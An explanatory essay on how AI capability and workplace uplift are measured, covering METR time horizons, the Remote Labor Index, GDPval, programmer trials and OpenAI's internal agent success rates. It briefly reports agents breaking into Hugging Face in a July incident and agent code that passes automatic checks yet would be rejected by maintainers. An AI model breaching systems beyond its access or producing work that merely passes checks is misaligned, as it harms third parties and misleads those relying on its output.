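Automatic scoring is a more serious problem. METR studied code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic checks. If they rejected half at every task length, even a model that passed every check would produce acceptable work only half the time, and no model would have a 50% horizon above zero. Maintainers would presumably accept a larger share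 on easy tasks, so real horizons would be above zero but much shorter than the published ones.

Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor visual perception. At those ratios, a model with a five-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on visual computer use. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

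A time horizon hardly makes sense in some fields, because the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this was true of understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, where higher-priced freelance programming jobs should generally take longer, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, and METR's researchers don't know why.

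### Tasks that require judgment

METR has begun to test models on work that no program can score. In June 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) reports that on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritize.

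The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks related to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rates newer models' results, such as those of Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

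Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, gives those ratings but also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Both statements could be true, since a design could meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher would choose to run. METR's ratings are the better guide to progress because they compare models over time. They show improvement, but from a low starting point and on a scale unrelated to hours. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

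### Which conclusions hold

The chart is good evidence that AI has improved very quickly at well-specified technical tasks. The longest tasks take humans roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a far larger factor than any plausible error in those times.

How long the trend will last is uncertain. Moss found that four different trend shapes fit the existing data about equally well but give very different forecasts. According to METR, changing a single assumption in the AI Futures Project's forecast, about whether each doubling gets easier, can move its date for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

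The exact horizon of a current model deserves much less trust. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's list of limitations, has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, so it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally either. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

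The chart is even weaker evidence about whole jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that records of research work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than extrapolations from the chart. METR also says that doubling a model's horizon doesn't double the amount of work it can take over. An agent might need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes longer to fix.

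The meaning of a horizon of several years is also unclear. It could describe an AI that does a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that does the whole project alone. METR's tasks don't distinguish between these two cases, because none of them involves back-and-forth with a person.

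## Paid projects given to AI agents: the Remote Labor Index and GDPval

METR's tasks are measured by length and have no price, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 come closer to paid work. In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, agents attempt whole freelance projects and people judge whether a client would accept the results. In OpenAI's GDPval, models do tasks from 44 mostly office-based occupations, and professionals compare the results with a person's work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on RLI and 84.9% on GDPval.

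### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 in all. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The professionals reported their hours and what they earned, or estimated a fair price for doing the work again. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but half took under 11.5 hours and half cost under $200.

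One project is to make five short 3D animations showing off a new earbud design, working from a few pictures. Another is to make six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs from a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements.

The agent receives the brief, the files and an instruction not to ask questions. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators forgive small flaws in the agent's work if the professional's has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

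The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. "Dollars earned" is the sum of the original prices of those projects, although nobody pays the agent.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, equivalent to six of the 240 projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. One agent produced an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

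By February 2026, the best score had risen only to 4.2%, with Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the originally reported score of 16.1% for Fable 5.

The set-up had also improved. The agents tested at launch had a spending limit of $30 per project and, by default, one hour. Those tested in July had a limit of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, with up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revised it.

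Better set-ups explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that the evaluators had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, though on a larger budget.

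Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals for these rates. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's result would be compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 21%, and Manus's with about 1% to 5%. The rise from Manus to Fable 5 is therefore much too large to be due to chance, though chance could easily explain the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

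### Counting projects or counting dollars

Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch but earned only 1.2% of the possible pay ($1,720 of $143,991), because it succeeded mainly on cheap projects. The choice of measure also affected the ranking. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 compared with $1,180.

The difference is larger in this invented example. Suppose a test has 60 small projects worth $100 each and 40 large ones worth $1,350 each, for a total of $60,000. An agent that completes 30 small projects and no large ones has an automation rate of 30% but earns $3,000, only 5% of the money. If its successor completes 25 small projects and two large ones, the automation rate falls to 27%, while the share of the money rises to 8.7%.

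The automation rate better measures how often a client would be satisfied, while the dollar share better measures how much of clients' spending the agent could replace. But the dollar share depends heavily on a few projects. The most expensive project in RLI cost $22,500, nearly 16% of the total value, so an agent that completed only that project would have earned far more than Manus did. Completing it would add only 0.4 percentage points to the automation rate.

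A high price doesn't mean that a project is hard for AI, as OpenAI found with freelance programming jobs. A long completion time doesn't either, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on RLI don't fall as human hours rise.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of an occupation's tasks were digital. Workers in these occupations, which include jobs in health care, manufacturing, real estate and finance, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

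Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the finished work a professional produced for it. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quotation as a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

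The published GDPval scores come from 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation sees the request and ranks the deliverables without being told which came from a person. Graders may sometimes guess which came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties the person's.

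A model that equals the professionals would therefore score above 50% if any comparisons were ties. With 20% ties and the rest split evenly, for example, it would score 60%. GPT-5.2 on its highest effort setting won 50% of its comparisons and tied 21%, which puts it clearly ahead of the human work.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

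Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models, but it compares them only with each other, so its ratings don't measure how often a model would beat a professional. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866. The reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is fixed at 1600. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model.

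### Why the scores differ so much

Three OpenAI models have scores on both benchmarks, though the settings sometimes differed.

| Model | RLI automation rate | GDPval score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 84.9% |

On GDPval's tasks, a client's acceptance would probably be easier to win than a grader's preference, so the acceptance standard may not be why RLI's scores are low. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", 23% favored GPT-5's version, and most of the others were "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so fewer than a fifth of its deliverables were unfit for use. Under an acceptance rule, it might have scored above 80% instead of 39%.

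Grading by preference can be more lenient when a file looks good but has a flaw that is hard to spot. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how closely graders on either benchmark match the judgment of a paying customer. But the difference in grading rules could push the scores either way, so it is a poor explanation for a gap as large as 39% versus 1.7%.

The difference in the work is a better explanation. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, and end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. An RLI project often requires several files that must match, such as a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic images of the same bathroom. Agents often can't tell when such work has gone wrong. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

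RLI agents also work with weaker tools than many freelancers do. They use a Linux computer, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they use free alternatives. When the benchmark launched, some agents made videos with Google's Veo 3, which rendered text poorly. RLI scores therefore depend partly on the software available to the agents.

File format matters in GDPval too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 14% on plain text but 45% to 48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. The gap may exist only because plain-text tasks come from different occupations, but a different mix of formats could still have changed the overall score a lot.

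### Which work the tests leave out

Companies tend to put work on freelance sites when they can describe it to a stranger and don't need that person afterward. RLI covers an even narrower range of work, from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes work that requires a team, ongoing contact with the client or a long wait for results, as well as work whose deliverables evaluators can't view in a web browser. Much of what remains is visual design, video and audio.

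Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. The exclusion lowers the automation rate. If writing made up a fifth of the projects and Fable 5 completed 80% of them, its score would be about 29% instead of 15.8%. Leaving these categories out is reasonable for a test meant to track progress, but it makes the score a poor estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

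GDPval covers a broader range of occupations but gives each the same number of tasks, however many people work in it. A score of 84.9% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 84.9% of the work behind $3 trillion in wages. The 220 tasks are also public, so later models could have trained on them, whereas RLI keeps 230 of its 240 projects private.

Neither benchmark lets the agent talk to the client. A freelancer can ask which of two styles the client prefers, show a draft and revise it. The RLI agent has to guess, and evaluators compare its work with a freelancer's, which may reflect the client's answers. On the other hand, agents in both benchmarks don't have to find out what the client wants, because reviewers made sure the instructions were complete. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data.

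### Judging and checking the work

RLI's evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. As a better safeguard, the researchers rechecked every pass at launch. They also reviewed 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case in which evaluators had wrongly failed the agent.

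GDPval's graders compared work that was closer in quality, and they agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, so even an excellent model would lose some comparisons, and the highest achievable score is probably below 100%.

Human grading is expensive, and a single GDPval comparison takes more than an hour, so developers are tempted to use AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one for RLI and adjusted it to match the human pass rate of 3.3% on earlier models. On newer models it passed far too much work, giving GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 one of 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human graders. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI judges may therefore be adequate for comparing models, but a rise in the pass rate they report could mean only that models have become better at producing work that looks finished.

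Customers have to check the work too. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional would need to try the model once, review the result and redo the task if necessary:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time a person needs to do the task alone. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a person and had a win rate of 39%. The expected time is about 360 minutes, so the professional would be only 1.12 times faster than without AI.

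By this formula, trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% for GPT-5. With GPT-5.5's score and the same times, the professional would be about 2.3 times faster. The estimate leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

The same reasoning applies to a $200 project in RLI. With a 15.8% chance of success, trying the agent first saves an average of about $32 in freelancer fees. This is only worthwhile if running the agent and checking its work cost less than that, and Fable 5's budget was up to $150 per project. A client might reasonably ignore an agent that can do about one project in six, unless the client can tell in advance which projects it will complete.

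### Why pass rates can jump

As on METR's graded tasks, improvements that fall short of the pass mark don't count toward RLI's automation rate. To detect them, evaluators also compare the agents' work with one another's. At launch, Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by only four completed projects, but the ratings from these comparisons imply that Manus's work would beat Gemini's about 64% of the time.

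Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies from project to project along a bell curve, and clients have a fixed standard two standard deviations above the agent's current average. About 2% of projects pass. If each new model raises average quality by one standard deviation, the pass rate rises to 16%, then 50%, then 84%. The same improvement one model earlier would have raised it from 0.1% to 2%, which looks like almost no progress. RLI's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% resembles the step from 2% to 16%, but many other curves would fit two scores equally well, so forecasting 50% for the next model would be rash.

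*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against expecting sudden jumps in most work. It collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text tasks, and found that AI mostly improved gradually and across many tasks at once. This would be expected if tasks differ widely in difficulty, because AI would start to succeed at only a few at any time. RLI's projects may be more prone to jumps than text tasks, since many of them depend on the same skills that AI is weak at, such as inspecting a 3D model or operating design software. A model that became good at those skills could start passing many projects at once.

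## Trials that time programmers with and without AI

The agents in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval worked alone, but most people who use AI at work still do part of the job themselves. Uplift is how much having AI changes a person's speed or output. The most direct way to measure it is to time people on similar work with and without AI, and most of these trials have involved programmers.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

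In the best-known trial, 16 programmers took 19% longer on tasks when METR let them use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is about tools that are now old.

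The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI on each task. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, and they completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

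The coin toss matters because programmers normally choose when to use AI. Suppose someone uses AI only on easy tasks, which take an hour with or without it, and does three-hour tasks by hand. The tasks done with AI would take a third as long on average, even though AI saved no time. A coin toss tends to spread easy and hard tasks evenly between the two groups. Each programmer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out.

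Chance can still leave the groups unequal. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but the programmers' own predictions suggest that those tasks were slightly harder. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of AI and already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them and was unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Screen recordings showed that when programmers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for output and check it.

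### Felt speed and measured speed

The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. But a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their predictions and the actual times. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they had little chance to learn how much time AI saved them.

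Surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up, including those that AI companies run among their own staff, have the same problem. Someone who reports being 20% faster may be slower. Subtracting 40 percentage points from every answer would be wrong, though, because the gap comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own employees, many of whom presumably knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and METR concluded that both had overstated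 their gains.

Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If people exaggerate by the same factor each year, the rise is more reliable than either figure. But respondents gave both estimates in one sitting, so the rise may partly reflect a belief that AI has improved. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

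### The follow-up trial and the programmers who stayed out

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again assigned tasks at random but paid only $50 an hour.

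| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning programmers appeared to go from losing time with AI to saving it, but both late-2025 intervals include zero. METR considers the new data unreliable for estimating the true effect. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

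For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If the programmer submits all six of the 10% tasks but only one of the 60% tasks, the trial will understate the saving, measuring about 17%. Now suppose a colleague would save 60% on every task but refuses to take part. The average saving for the two of them is 45%, but the trial still measures 17%.

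Unfinished tasks may have added to the bias. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up mainly on the longest of these tasks, the ones they finished would be unusually short, and AI would seem to save less time than it did. Agents also made time harder to record, because people often worked on something else while an agent was running.

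METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than in early 2025. But it regards the data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, gives an overall speed-up of 6%. This rises to 20% under assumptions about the missing tasks and people that its author chose to produce a high figure. The trial has no timings for the missing people and tasks, so no reanalysis can settle how large the speed-up was.

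The refusals are weak evidence that AI now saves a lot of time. Many programmers in the 2025 trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average, and some said that working with AI took less effort. The cut in pay probably discouraged people too.

### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusals by studying work that people have already done with AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It had a language model estimate, from a shortened version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, and the resulting "time savings factor" ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

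Both times are rough. METR measured the time spent by counting every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message, so ten minutes spent only reading the agent's code didn't count. METR checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most were too high.

The transcripts also leave out work done without AI. Someone who spends four hours coding with AI at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, which is 2.5 times as fast overall.

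People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time in the work that one staff member reviewed by hand. METR (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how much this can matter. An engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five, and finishes four documents and 0.8 of a code change. If AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, the engineer finishes four of each.

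The new day's work would have taken 24 hours by hand, which implies that the engineer is three times as fast with AI. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, which implies a speedup of 1.67 times. The gain in value lies between these figures, and is about 2.2 times if value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes. Transcripts show only the new mix of work, which gives the largest of the three figures, so METR's transcript study treats its factors as a soft upper bound on true uplift.

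A figure from Anthropic has the same weakness. The company used its model Claude to estimate that AI had cut task times by 80% across 100,000 conversations, which would make people five times as fast on those tasks.

Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate how long changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex would have taken by hand. By their estimates, about 8% of the working days of 41 core contributors in the second quarter of 2026 included changes that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure is based on about two such days out of 101, but the share was also low, at about 1%, in the next two quarters, when there was more data. Epoch AI likewise treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved.

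### Why earlier trials found larger gains

Several earlier trials found that AI helped a lot. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes one in which programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training, and that the task is unlike most software work. METR's programmers, by contrast, were changing code with a long history and strict standards.

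Cui and colleagues ran experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm, and those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers made most of the gains, while senior ones who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a similar pattern in customer support. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that productivity in their study rose by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% for novices. AI can give novices knowledge that experienced workers already have, so METR's programmers were among the people least likely to benefit in this way.

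The studies also measured different things. If people complete 26% more tasks in the same hours, each task takes about 21% less time, but only if the tasks stay the same size. With AI, people might split their work into smaller tasks or write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected a task to take, so a study that counted lines might have reported a gain where METR found a slowdown. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin toss and measuring time. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures in research on AI coding assistants and productivity, and a typical study used only five.

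*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) also counts output. It studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. Engineers who adopted the tools completed about 24% more pull requests, or packages of code changes, than the trend among non-adopters would predict (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). All the engineers already had older AI tools, so this is the extra gain from agents.

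The Microsoft engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so busier teams might have adopted them more. The researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes it less likely that adopters already differed from other engineers. This check doesn't rule out another change that affected adopters at the same time as the rollout. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

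Faster coding can also create work for other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined records from 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive without an equal rise in finished software. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. METR's trials counted the time a programmer spent on corrections after a review, but not the reviewer's time.

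### What uplift says about capability

The same model can help a newcomer and slow down an expert, so uplift is a poor measure of capability by itself. AI made experienced programmers slower in METR's 2025 trial, but METR also had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from the same projects, without the documentation and tests. Uplift can also rise without a better model if people learn to use the existing one well or run several agents at once.

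A slowdown is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks ability. A large speed-up on tasks chosen in advance, with no loss of quality, is much better evidence that a model is capable, because people could hardly save that much time if it couldn't do useful work. But the more AI helps, the harder it is to find people who will work without it, which makes METR's original design less reliable. METR has considered assigning each person to use AI for all their tasks or for none. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to join.

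A newer design gives everyone AI and compares models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot published on November 30, gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design comes closer to measuring progress in capability, because the people and the task stay comparable while the model changes. But the pilot covered only one optimization task and didn't measure how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

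## Success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also study the varied tasks that their own researchers give agents each day, whereas METR's pilot gave every participant the same task. OpenAI published its latest success rates for such work on November 18, 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimates that agents working without human help completed 46% of the October tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

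Researchers delegated these tasks because they wanted the results, so unlike METR's tasks, they didn't have to be gradable by a program. The drawback is that nobody kept the tasks the same from March to October.

### How OpenAI counted successes

An earlier post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), describes the original method. OpenAI started with records of most coding agent use across its research organization, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent then classified each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish.

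Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the reported success rate substantially. If researchers delegate 100 tasks, and 35 clearly succeed, 41 clearly fail and 24 are unclear, the reported rate is 35 out of 76, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%. The reported rate is too high if researchers tend to abandon failing sessions without a clear ending.

OpenAI's AI classifier may also be too lenient with newer models, as the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was. If so, some of the rise since March isn't real. OpenAI's September post doesn't include an error rate for the classifier.

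OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, but it doesn't explain in that post how it estimated the times or whether it assumed the person already knew the project. Familiarity with the project could matter a great deal, because outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code.

Counting only the tasks that agents complete without help also lowers the success rate. In the six months before the September post, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The total success rate for tasks of that length was therefore more than twice the unaided rate. Some of the help may have been unnecessary, since a researcher with a new idea might interrupt an agent that is doing well.

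OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when working alone, because the definition allows for human direction and requires success on only some of the longer tasks.

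OpenAI updated its method for the November figures and used the new version for both March and October. The rates for those two months are therefore comparable with each other, but not with the rates in the September post.

### When researchers delegate different tasks

OpenAI cautioned in November that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. This selection effect can hide progress completely. In the invented example below, researchers delegate 100 tasks each month but choose harder ones in October.

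| Month | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50% |
| October | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 45% |

The agents improved by 20 percentage points at both levels of difficulty, yet the overall rate fell, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. October's agents would have succeeded 70% of the time on March's mix of tasks.

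Something like this is probably happening at OpenAI, which found that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Reporting a separate success rate for each range of human time partly corrects for this. But two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent, and researchers may have moved toward the harder kind. In that case, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

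The mix of tasks can also make agents look better than they are. EconoTimes reports that from August 1 to October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If 30% of an agent's tasks were monitoring and 70% were writing this code, its overall success rate would be 41%. If the shares changed to 60% and 40%, the rate would rise to 57% without any change in the agent.

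That shift is also realistic. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that monitoring grew notably between January and August. Researchers also learn from experience which jobs agents can do, and may stop delegating the ones they can't. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether these changes outweigh the move to harder tasks.

OpenAI could separate improvements in its agents from changes in the tasks by running its October agents on a sample of the tasks from March. It could also send a random share of today's requests to an older model, much as in METR's pilot. Researchers might object to getting the weaker model, but the comparison would hold the mix of tasks constant.

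Some evidence that the improvement is real doesn't depend on the classifier. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Researchers would presumably go back to their colleagues if the agents' answers didn't work, even if they ask agents first out of habit.

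### Spending, code and experiments

OpenAI groups its other measures into inputs, process and outputs. One input is spending on agents. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October, these figures had risen to $2,400 and $23,000.

A fourfold rise in spending over two months may mean that researchers found more uses for agents, or more expensive ones. According to OpenAI, it can also reflect a switch to pricier models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave. Spending could rise even if agents got worse, because an agent that tries ten approaches before giving up costs more than one that succeeds immediately.

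Agent running time is also a measure of input. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. In this ratio, an hour of any agent's time is weighted the same as an hour of a researcher's, regardless of what the agent produces.

OpenAI also tracks how its researchers direct their effort, and contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew 77% from January through September. OpenAI linked the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The growth is another reason the tasks agents received in autumn may differ from those in spring, but it is not evidence about the agents' capability.

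OpenAI's process measures include researchers' views. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the headcount answer would mean that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, since 60 people with agents would match 100 without. These answers are considered guesses about the agents' value, and METR's trials showed that such guesses can be very wrong.

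OpenAI counts lines of code and experiments as outputs, but they are better seen as activity, because neither necessarily leads to a better model. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commentator Grendel1209 (2026) read the November charts as showing about eight times as much code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 doubted that productivity had risen nearly as much as the amount of code.

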